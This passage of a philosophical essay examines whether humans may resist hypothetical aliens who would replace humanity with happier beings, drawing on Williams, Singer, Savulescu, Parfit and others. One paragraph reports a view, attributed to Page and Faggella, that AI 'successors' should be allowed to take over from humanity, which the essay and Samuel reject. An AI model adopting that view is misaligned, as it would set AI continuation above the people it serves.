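*Beings who never come to exist.* If the replacers had won, billions of very happy beings might have lived. On Hong's assumption, none of them is worse off for never having existed, and nobody can apologise to them or compensate them. Preventing their existence may still have been wrong, since Parfit's example about resources suggests that an act can be wrong even when no victim can complain of it.

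If the resister wins, the happy beings whom the replacers would have created will never exist, so she cannot owe them anything. A composer who gives up a symphony to nurse her dying mother may regret the music, but she owes the symphony nothing. The resister may still have a reason to let such beings exist, and if the replacers later asked to create them on an empty planet, she should not get in the way. She could, however, owe something to people who will exist whether she wins or loses, such as the children some of the replacers are already expecting. If her victory makes their lives worse, they will be able to complain to her.

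### To whom the collaborator owes anything

Resisting is tragic only if submitting or collaborating would also wrong someone. A man without dependants who willingly accepts his own removal wrongs no living human, since he never promised to fight for the species. He does not wrong the humans who will never be born either. If the resister owes nothing to the happy beings who will never exist because she resisted, he likewise owes nothing to those humans.

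The man who leads the replacers to forty people in a cellar, perhaps betraying their trust, breaks a constraint for the greater good, so he is much more like Walzer's politician than the resister is. If the replacers' plan is justified, he may have dirty hands; otherwise he is an accomplice to forty murders. If the resister wins, she may still be able to apologize to the families of the replacers she killed and give them some help, but if he wins, every human being to whom he could make amends will eventually be gone. Since it is better to make a mistake that can be repaired, this gives someone who is unsure which side is right a reason not to choose his.

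Some collaborators do not betray anyone. A doctor might go to the removal centres to make sure that people die without pain. Aid agencies face a similar problem when armed groups exploit the food and medicine they bring to refugee camps. If the agencies stay, they help to prolong a war, and if they leave, they abandon people in need. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, whom Coady discusses, says that these agencies have *spattered hands*, because the dirt comes from what others do. The doctor's hands may be spattered too. She could owe her patients the truth about what will happen to them, but she does not owe them an apology for killing them.

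Someone could also join the replacers to restrain them. Victor Tadros argues that a person may take part in a war she knows to be unjust in order to make it less brutal. Coady objects that a single recruit can hardly expect to achieve enough to make up for what the army will require her to do. His objection seems right about an ordinary soldier, but it would not apply to an adviser who could persuade the replacers to let the last generation live out their lives.

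A parent who submits on her children's behalf has the most to answer for. The widow who lets the replacers take her two sons fails people who depend on her completely. She plainly wrongs them if she could have hidden them. The case is harder if she could have saved them only by shooting a replacer who had not forfeited any rights, and it is the most promising candidate for a tragedy.

### Agamemnon at Aulis

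In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses a case from the Greek playwright Aeschylus. Agamemnon is leading a fleet to Troy on Zeus's orders, but the goddess Artemis has sent winds that keep it at Aulis, where his men are starving. A prophet tells him that the ships can sail only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. If he refuses, he disobeys Zeus, and Iphigenia may die anyway with everyone else. Nussbaum thinks he could hardly have chosen differently. Yet the chorus condemns him, largely, on her reading, because of the spirit in which he acts. Once he has decided, his men gag Iphigenia and lift her over the altar like a goat, and he behaves as if a right decision made the killing itself right, and even something to desire.

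Walzer says that a politician who refuses to order torture remains innocent, although he fails to do the right thing and may fail in the duties of his office. Agamemnon cannot stay innocent that way, since his men and perhaps his daughter will die if he refuses. So a conflict can be tragic even if one choice is less bad than the other, although it would not then be a moral dilemma in the strict sense. Bellamy reports in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war* that Brian Orend thinks supreme emergencies are tragedies, in which every option is a severe violation. On his view, a leader does wrong whether he bombs civilians or lets his people die.

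The widow's choice could be like this, but the conditions are hard to meet. If she could protect her sons only by killing two of the replacers' children, she would not wrong her sons by refusing, just as a father does not wrong his sick daughter by declining to murder a neighbour's child for a heart. Parents owe their children protection, but not by every means. So when the killing is plainly forbidden, she does no wrong by submitting, and resisting is an error. When it is plainly permitted, because the replacer is liable or has very little to complain of, she ought to resist, and doing so is not a serious wrong. The conflict is tragic only in between, where the replacer has a strong claim not to be killed and the boys have a strong claim that she should kill him. His claim is likely to be strongest if he threatens them justifiably and against his will, as a reluctant conscript might.

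Nussbaum's point about Agamemnon's attitude applies more widely. A resister who has decided to shoot may find it easier if she thinks of the replacers as vermin, and a collaborator may find it easier to give up the people in the cellar if he calls their deaths a holy sacrifice. Even if they chose rightly, thinking this way would add a wrong that the situation did not force on them.

### Telling the three verdicts apart

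Someone who has decided that some wrong remains can ask who could complain, what repair is due, and whether the resister should act differently if the same situation arose again.

| | Justified wrong | Dirty hands | Tragic conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could complain? | The person whose right she infringed, though he has reason to accept her explanation | A person she gravely wronged, who has no reason to accept it | A person she gravely wronged, but someone else could have complained as seriously if she had chosen differently |
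| What repair is due? | Explanation, apology and compensation | The same, with an admission of guilt and perhaps a penance | The same, to whichever side she wronged |
| Should she act differently next time? | She need not | No, unless there is a cleaner way | Neither choice would clear her, so she should try to avoid having to choose |

If the woman who lives alone was permitted to shoot the replacer at her door, hers is the easiest case. She can give his family an explanation that he had reason to accept. She owes them an apology and perhaps some money, but she would be permitted to do the same again. But if a resister destroys the ship to prevent eight billion deaths that the replacers had no right to cause, no explanation can answer the cook's daughter's complaint. The resister should then admit her guilt, even though she ought to destroy the ship again if nothing else would prevent those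 deaths.

She would also have to look for a workable alternative. Coady writes about political leaders who inherit an unjust war and have to continue it for a while to end it well. He thinks people who plead necessity have a duty to change the circumstances that made the wrong necessary. If they make no effort to do so, their plea "should ring hollow". A resister who has killed for her sons and then refuses to attend the truce talks, or votes against closing the farms that brought the replacers to earth, cannot keep saying that she had no choice.

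## Testing for plain error, and settling how much blame is due

A resister with dirty hands can at least say that she chose rightly. Her harshest critic thinks that letting the replacers go ahead was the better choice, and that she owes their dead the ordinary apology of someone who did wrong.

### The argument that resisting is a mistake

The critic's case has three premises.

1. The world would be impartially better if the replacers succeeded.
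2. Nobody ought to prevent the impartially better outcome.
3. Loyalty to humanity does not defeat that duty.

He concludes that she ought not to have stopped them. (Strictly, he also has to show that nothing else defeats the duty, such as her own right to life.)

The second premise is less demanding than consequentialism, because it requires people only to keep out of the way, not to volunteer for removal. In many cases that seems right. You may keep your money when a famine charity asks for it, but you may not cut the phone lines so that nobody else can give. Other cases count against the premise. Suppose a surgeon is coming to your house to take your organs, which would save five of his patients, and nobody will ever find out. If you bolt the door, the five die and you have prevented the better outcome, yet few people think you should leave it open.

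| | 1. The outcome is better | 2. Nobody ought to prevent it | 3. Loyalty does not defeat the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians | Accept, given the facts | Accept | Accept |
| Defenders of constraints | Can accept | Reject | Can accept |
| Defenders of partiality | Can accept | Can accept as a general rule | Reject, up to a limit |
| Williams | Rejects | Rejects | Sees no such duty to defeat |

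Defenders of constraints hold that a surgeon must not cut you open, however many patients he would save, so they let you bolt the door against him. But if the resister shoots a replacer who has not forfeited his right to live, many of these defenders will still say that she did wrong, because she violated that right and not because he was working for a better world. Defenders of partiality, such as Scheffler, who argues for a personal prerogative, can say that she may put her own life and attachments first until others would lose too much. Williams doubts both that the replacers' world is "simply better" and that such a ranking would tell anyone what to do.

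So the argument is decisive only for people who already let outcomes settle what we may prevent. Singer is one of them.

### What Singer and Savulescu say about the aliens

In a 2009 reply to Williams, which Grau quotes, Singer finds it "fantastic to imagine" that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever decide that there was no alternative to removing our species. But if there were no alternative, he thinks the right and courageous thing would be to reject the instinct to back one's own country, race, religion or species whether it is right or wrong. Singer answers Williams's question about which side we are on by saying, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

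Singer's answer is direct but conditional. He supposes that removing humanity is the only way to avoid "much greater injustice and misery". The aliens would then be preventing a terrible harm, and a resister who stopped them would leave its victims to suffer it. He does not mention aliens who merely want to fill the earth with happier beings. His general theory might condemn resistance to them too, since he insists that he counts pleasures and satisfactions as well as suffering. But someone who agrees with him about the misery could still think that nobody has to die to make room for extra happiness.

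Singer's slogan also does not identify which side does what is right. A resister who believes that anyone may bolt the door against the surgeon can sincerely accept it. To show that the slogan counts against her, Singer needs the second premise, which does not follow from rejecting tribal instincts.

Julian Savulescu's answer is less direct. Grau reports that Savulescu compares a post-human who tries to kill a human being for the sake of a better world with someone who tries to kill a deaf person for the same reason. Savulescu concludes that resistance is justified, but on grounds of self-interest. On his view, people can be morally required to give up their lives, for instance for their country, and still have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether people who believe in universal moral principles could justify resistance *by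 those principles*, and Savulescu offers them a reason to set morality aside.

The objection seems right, though Savulescu does accurately describe one kind of resister, who thinks she ought to go, cannot face it, and runs. She would be wrong by her own standards, even if running was sensible. But self-interest does not explain a sniper who could escape tonight and stays to protect strangers in a cellar. *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics* (Queloz 2024) recounts Williams's complaint that philosophers who sort all reasons into "moral" and "prudential" leave out almost everything. They leave out, for example, attachments and loyalties to particular people. The sniper acts for a reason of that sort, so a critic who calls her selfish has misdescribed her.

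Grau doubts that the two camps will ever agree. Williams presents the aliens as a case that should make utilitarians uncomfortable with their theory, and Singer accepts the uncomfortable conclusion. Neither response shows that the other is confused, so a judge has to ask whether there is something wrong with taking sides at all.

### Whether a racist could say the same

Singer lists race as well as species among the tribal instincts, and Savulescu argues that racists and sexists can use race and sex just as Williams's humanists use "human". If "they're human" is a good enough reason to fight for someone, it is hard to see why "they're white" is not.

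Williams had tried to head this off. In *The Human Prejudice* he points out that few racists have treated a bare mention of race as a reason. At first they simply discriminated, and when somebody demanded a justification, they told false stories about the intellectual or moral weakness of black people, which helped sustain the system. People who favour human beings do so openly and do not usually add such a story. Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident, since racists could drop the stories and carry on. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have worked in practice, and that Williams admitted the difference does not rule out that favouring humans is a prejudice.

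That answer clears Williams of a mistake, but it doesn't help defend the resister, because a racist who gave up his bad science and said only "because he's white" would be no better than before.

Savulescu's other complaint is that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on who can interbreed or on the structure of someone's chromosomes. He imagines that we discover half the human population is made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he infers that species does not matter to us. Grau thinks this shows only that the *biologist's* idea of a species does not matter. We would still regard our silicon neighbours as human beings in the everyday sense, which is older than genetics. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and according to Grau she too denies that Williams relied on a simple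 biological concept.

Grau takes this everyday sense from Raimond Gaita and from the American philosopher Cora Diamond, who pointed out in 1978 that we do not eat our dead. A corpse cannot think or suffer, so mental capacities cannot explain why we refuse to eat one. We refuse because it is the body of a human being. This is good evidence against Savulescu's claim that what we really value in one another is the characteristics that make us persons. McMahan, whom Grau quotes, concedes that a theory based on individual capacities has trouble justifying our funerals. He asks whether this is a reason to doubt the theory or the practice.

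Diamond's example shows that the idea of a human being affects how we treat one another in ways that most of us would be sorry to lose. But it does not answer the comparison with race, because an everyday concept can be rich in meaning and still be vicious. In a slave-owning society, "white" also carried ideas about honour and kinship that went beyond biology, and it determined who could eat together and where people were buried.

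A better reply is that loyalty to humans need not deny outsiders equal moral standing. *Slandering Speciesism*, a symposium paper, observes that people have thought being human was *sufficient* for our moral status, but never that it was *necessary*. They have always been able to imagine aliens they would recognise as equals, such as the crowd in the *Star Wars* cantina. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, makes a similar point with the Vulcans of *Star Trek*. It concludes only that we cannot easily dismiss favouring humans as the same sort of thing as racism, not that favouring humans is justified. Racists, by contrast, typically did make the right ancestry a condition of full standing. A resister can grant that the replacers have every right she has, and still fight them because they have come to remove her neighbours.

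Recognising outsiders as equals is not enough to avoid racism, though. A white shopkeeper who hires only whites is still a racist if he accepts that black shopkeepers may hire only blacks. It also matters what the loyalty leads people to do. A woman from a persecuted minority who joins an uprising because soldiers are killing "us" picks her side by ethnicity, as the soldiers do, but nobody thinks this makes her a racist. Both a racist and the woman he wants to kill can appeal to their side. So Singer and Savulescu are right that naming your side justifies nothing by itself, but people who name it are not necessarily wrong to fight.

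The comparison is awkward in another way. *Racism, Speciesism, and the Argument from Analogy* (2024) reports that historically oppressed groups have criticised Singer's original argument for likening the wrongs they suffered to the wrongs we do to animals, which they find dehumanising. Critics who apply the argument to the aliens cast people who are about to disappear as the bigots, and the powerful newcomers removing them as the victims of bigotry.

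A resister can still deserve comparison with a racist. Williams says that a white man who thinks the only question about other people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. With animals that is the only question there could be, since they cannot argue with us. But the alien visitors could, and Williams thinks a human who took the same attitude to them would have seriously underestimated the problem. Someone who fires on the replacers' envoys because she does not care what an alien has to say shares the racist's fault, even if she turns out to have been entitled to fight.

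The same charge now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing the idea that digital minds should take over. Sigal Samuel recounts this in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which also describes a symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and suggested that if AI could carry it further, we should perhaps let it. People who hold this view think it is wrong to suppress such machines, even if humans go extinct as a result. Samuel replies that value is always value *to* someone, not something assigned from a cosmic vantage point, and that we are valuable to us. Like Williams's similar view, this rejects the critic's first premise,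 so it will not persuade someone who accepts that premise. But the successors do not yet exist, so a human can resist this plan without harming anybody, by declining to build them.

### Turning the case round

A resister can test whether she is just favoring her own side by imagining that humans are the wiser party. Suppose human ships reach a planet whose inhabitants are much less capable than we are, quarrel constantly, and cannot be talked out of their prejudices. The humans are honest and kind. They know that the planet would be better, judged impartially, with human settlers and no natives. They propose to kill the natives painlessly, and some of the natives start shooting at them.

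Most people would probably say that the humans should go home, and that a native who shoots at the landing party has not made a mistake. Our history influences that reaction, because colonisers often claimed to be wiser than the people whose land they wanted, and they were lying or deceiving themselves. We should discount that influence here, since we have stipulated that these humans are right to claim they are wiser. But even when we try hard to believe it, the natives' lack of ability does not seem to make killing them much easier to defend.

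The new lives do not add much to the case for replacement either. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen argued that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since there would be no pigs if nobody ate them. *Taking Life* (2011), a discussion of killing animals, applies this argument to human beings. It imagines people rearing clones for their organs and using the proceeds to rear the next generation. When Buddhists protest, a modern Stephen replies that the clones have the strongest interest of all in the trade, because in an all-Buddhist world there would be no clones.

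Hardly anyone would accept this. *Taking Life* concludes that anyone who defends meat eating by saying that new animals replace those we kill will find it hard not to defend the trade in clones too, unless they favour human beings merely for their species. That conclusion is no problem for Williams, who does favour human beings as such. But it is a problem for a resister who eats bacon on Stephen's grounds and then objects when the replacers tell her that happier beings will follow her. She can reply that humans are different, but not that the replacers' reasoning is absurd.

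We can also suppose that the natives keep another intelligent species in pits and butcher them, that they will never stop, and that the human visitors can free the captives only by killing the natives who run the pits. Many people would now support the landing and say that a guard who shoots to keep the pits open does wrong. The guard may love his people as much as the natives in the first version loved theirs, but our judgment changes because of what he is fighting to protect. Part of this judgment also applies to a human resister whose victory would keep factory farms running.

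The test applies to methods too. If the natives kidnapped the children on the human ship and threatened to kill them one by one, we would not accept their weakness and desperation as an excuse. So a resister cannot claim that her own weakness and desperation entitle her to do the same to the replacers.

The test exposes special pleading on either side. A resister who would cheer for the human ships fails it, because she thinks that stronger and wiser beings may clear a planet only when she is one of them. But another resister could say that *every* people may defend itself against those who come to kill it. She would accept that the natives may shoot at humans, perhaps at her own son, and nothing in the test shows that she is wrong. Replacers can also pass if they would make way for beings still better than themselves, as can a collaborator who agrees that humans should go and that the natives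 should have gone too. If the test counts against replacement itself, it does so through our reaction to the human landing, which most of us find appalling even after granting everything the settlers claim.

Williams's comparison helps explain why resisters can pass. He likens the alien story to that of a people defending its culture against a group that wants to dominate or assimilate it. A Spaniard can understand a Basque separatist's loyalty to the Basque Country without sharing it, because he cares about Spain. Unlike animals on earth, the aliens could be as loyal to their species as humans are to theirs. A resister who tells them "these are my people" gives a reason they might also give, so she can expect them to understand it and has to recognise it when they use it.

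But the comparison suits Williams's milder aliens, who would only remove our cultural peculiarities, better than it suits the replacers, because a Basque child raised speaking Spanish still lives to grow up. Many Basques who loved their language condemned the separatists who killed for it, and this did not make them traitors to their culture. Humans who face only a change of customs have about the same case for using force as the Basque separatists, while humans who face killing have a stronger case than any cultural separatist because their lives are at stake.

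### Clare and the stranger

Even if the critic is right that the resister should have let the replacers proceed, we still have to ask how much she is to blame.

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that Clare can either benefit her child or give a much greater benefit to a stranger. She loves her child, so she benefits him. If we ought always to do what makes the outcome best, Clare acts wrongly. But things would go worse if parents stopped loving their children as she does. It would therefore also be wrong for her to make herself lose this love, which makes this a case of blameless wrongdoing.

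A mother who hides her two sons from the replacers is much like Clare. She hides them out of the same love that got her up in the night when they were ill. If hiding them is wrong, we can say so without thinking she should have been a colder person.

The comparison with Clare weakens as the mother's methods become more violent. Clare fails to help the stranger, but she takes nothing from him. If she had killed him to get a kidney for her son, we would not call her blameless, even though she would have acted from the same love and should still keep it. So acting from a good motive does not always make someone blameless. A mother who shoots a replacer on the stairs is more to blame than Clare but less than someone who kills for a kidney, because the replacer, unlike the stranger, had come for her sons.

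Other resisters have less defensible motives. A man who shoots aliens because he hates them would be better off without the hatred, so Parfit's reasoning does not protect him from blame. Loyalty to the whole species is harder to assess. It leads people to enter burning buildings to save strangers, but it also makes it easier for them to ignore what happens in slaughterhouses. If it would be wrong to lose this loyalty, that must be because the loyalty does more good than harm, which opponents of speciesism doubt.

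Parfit's reasoning is also less secure in this case than in Clare's. He approves of Clare's love because of the good that such love does over a lifetime. But a mother's love for her sons could do only good for twenty years and then, in one afternoon, help to prevent a vastly better world. A critic who judges everything by its results would have to say that she ought to have stopped loving her sons that morning, if she could. Nobody can stop loving her children that quickly because the facts have changed. That is a good reason not to blame her, but it only excuses her for having the motive, without showing that the motive was still worth having.

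### Excuses, and reasonable doubt

Suppose two drivers go through a red light, one because his passenger is bleeding to death and the other because a wasp has just stung him in the eye. The first is justified, so a policeman who understood the situation should wave him through, and another driver with a dying passenger could also go through the light. The second has only an excuse. The policeman may let him off afterwards but should not wave him through, and nobody can treat his case as a precedent.

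If the resister is merely excused, other humans should not follow her example, outsiders should not help her, and the replacers may stop her, though they should then be gentle with her. If she is justified, others in her position may do as she does, although an agent-relative permission might not allow outsiders to help.

Fear is the most obvious excuse, but how much it excuses depends on circumstances. A woman who wakes to find a replacer beside her son's bed has only seconds to react. A sniper who spends a month choosing his rooftop may be just as frightened of dying, but he has had time to consider whether he ought to be there. If both act wrongly, he deserves more blame than she does.

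Doubt can do more than excuse. A resister who reasonably thinks that the replacers are lying is right to resist, relative to her evidence, so she needs no forgiveness. She would have plenty of grounds for suspicion, because the replacers would gain if she believed them, nobody could reverse the plan if they turned out to be wrong, and history contains many false claims that some people had to go for everyone's good.

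Doubt about whether the replacers are right gives a strict utilitarian less reason to fight than one might expect. On Hong's figures, replacing one human adds 999 units of well-being if the replacers are right. Suppose it loses only the human's 1 unit if they are wrong. For a utilitarian who thinks there is a one per cent chance that they are right, giving way has an expected gain of 9.99 units and an expected loss of 0.99. By this reckoning she should fight only if she puts the chance below one in a thousand, or below about one in a million if the promised gain were a thousand times larger.

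This is a strange result, because a liar could then talk her out of her life simply by promising more. Most people would conclude that she need not gamble her own life and her children's on such odds. If they are right, part of the reason, besides her uncertainty, must be that the size of a promised benefit does not settle what she has to give up. Anyone who believes that has a reason to reject the critic's second premise even when the promise is true.

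A resister who knows that the replacers are right about the outcome cannot plead doubt about the facts, so any mistake she makes is a moral one, and people disagree about whether moral mistakes excuse. A slave owner who sincerely believed in slavery still deserves serious blame, because he had every opportunity to learn better and a strong interest in not doing so. The resister also has an interest in concluding that she may resist.

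Her question is much harder than his. McMahan changed his mind about whether the villagers may shoot at the bombers, and Steinhoff still disagrees with him. Both philosophers had years to consider the matter in safety. If a mother gives the wrong answer with a replacer on the stairs, it would be harsh to blame her much for it. The resister who takes children hostage does not deserve the same leniency, because nobody in the dispute defends hostage-taking and it is easy to see that it is wrong.

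### The higher court

Williams might think that even this much judging goes too far. He warned that if we hope to improve humanity until we can justify every aspect of its hold on the world before "a higher court", we will either deceive ourselves that we have succeeded or recognise that we will always fail and come to despise our own species.

This could happen to a collaborator. She suspects that any reluctance she feels to die is prejudice, and that her grief for her children is too, since a better observer would grieve equally for everyone. Any reason she gives for valuing human life comes from a human being, so it is open to the same suspicion.

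Singer and Savulescu would reply that an Ideal Observer would judge humanity less harshly. They complain that Williams's version notices only suffering. An observer who also took account of happiness would find much to encourage him, and Singer thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect him to want the planet destroyed. Grau answers that nobody who really took in all the world's suffering would find much consolation in its pleasures. He draws a comparison with *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Alyosha says he would not agree to make everyone happy if it required torturing a single child to death. Even if Singer is right about the observer, his optimism cannot comfort this resister, because we have assumed that the verdict on humanity is unfavourable.

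But someone can believe that a world without humans would contain more good without hating herself or finding humans loathsome. An actor may know that the play would be better with his understudy in the part, yet still think well of himself and even refuse to step down. If the belief did make people miserable, that would be a reason not to dwell on it, but it wouldn't be evidence that the belief was false.

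The complaint is also narrower than it may seem. Williams objects to the demand that humanity justify *every* aspect of its hold on the world. Someone who asks the resister why she shot a particular replacer is not demanding that. The person asking may be the replacer's daughter, who can speak for herself and has a better claim to an answer than the universe does. Williams's warning does not entitle the resister to refuse her an answer.

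It matters how we tell a resister that she was wrong, if she was. Suppose the replacer on the stairs would have let her sons live out their lives, and she knew it. We could tell her that she should not have killed him, since nobody was going to hurt the boys. Or we could tell her that she should have cared less about two boys when there were billions of others to consider. She could accept the first criticism, be ashamed of the killing, and go on loving her sons as before. She would be right to ignore the second, because accepting it would mean being ashamed of that love.
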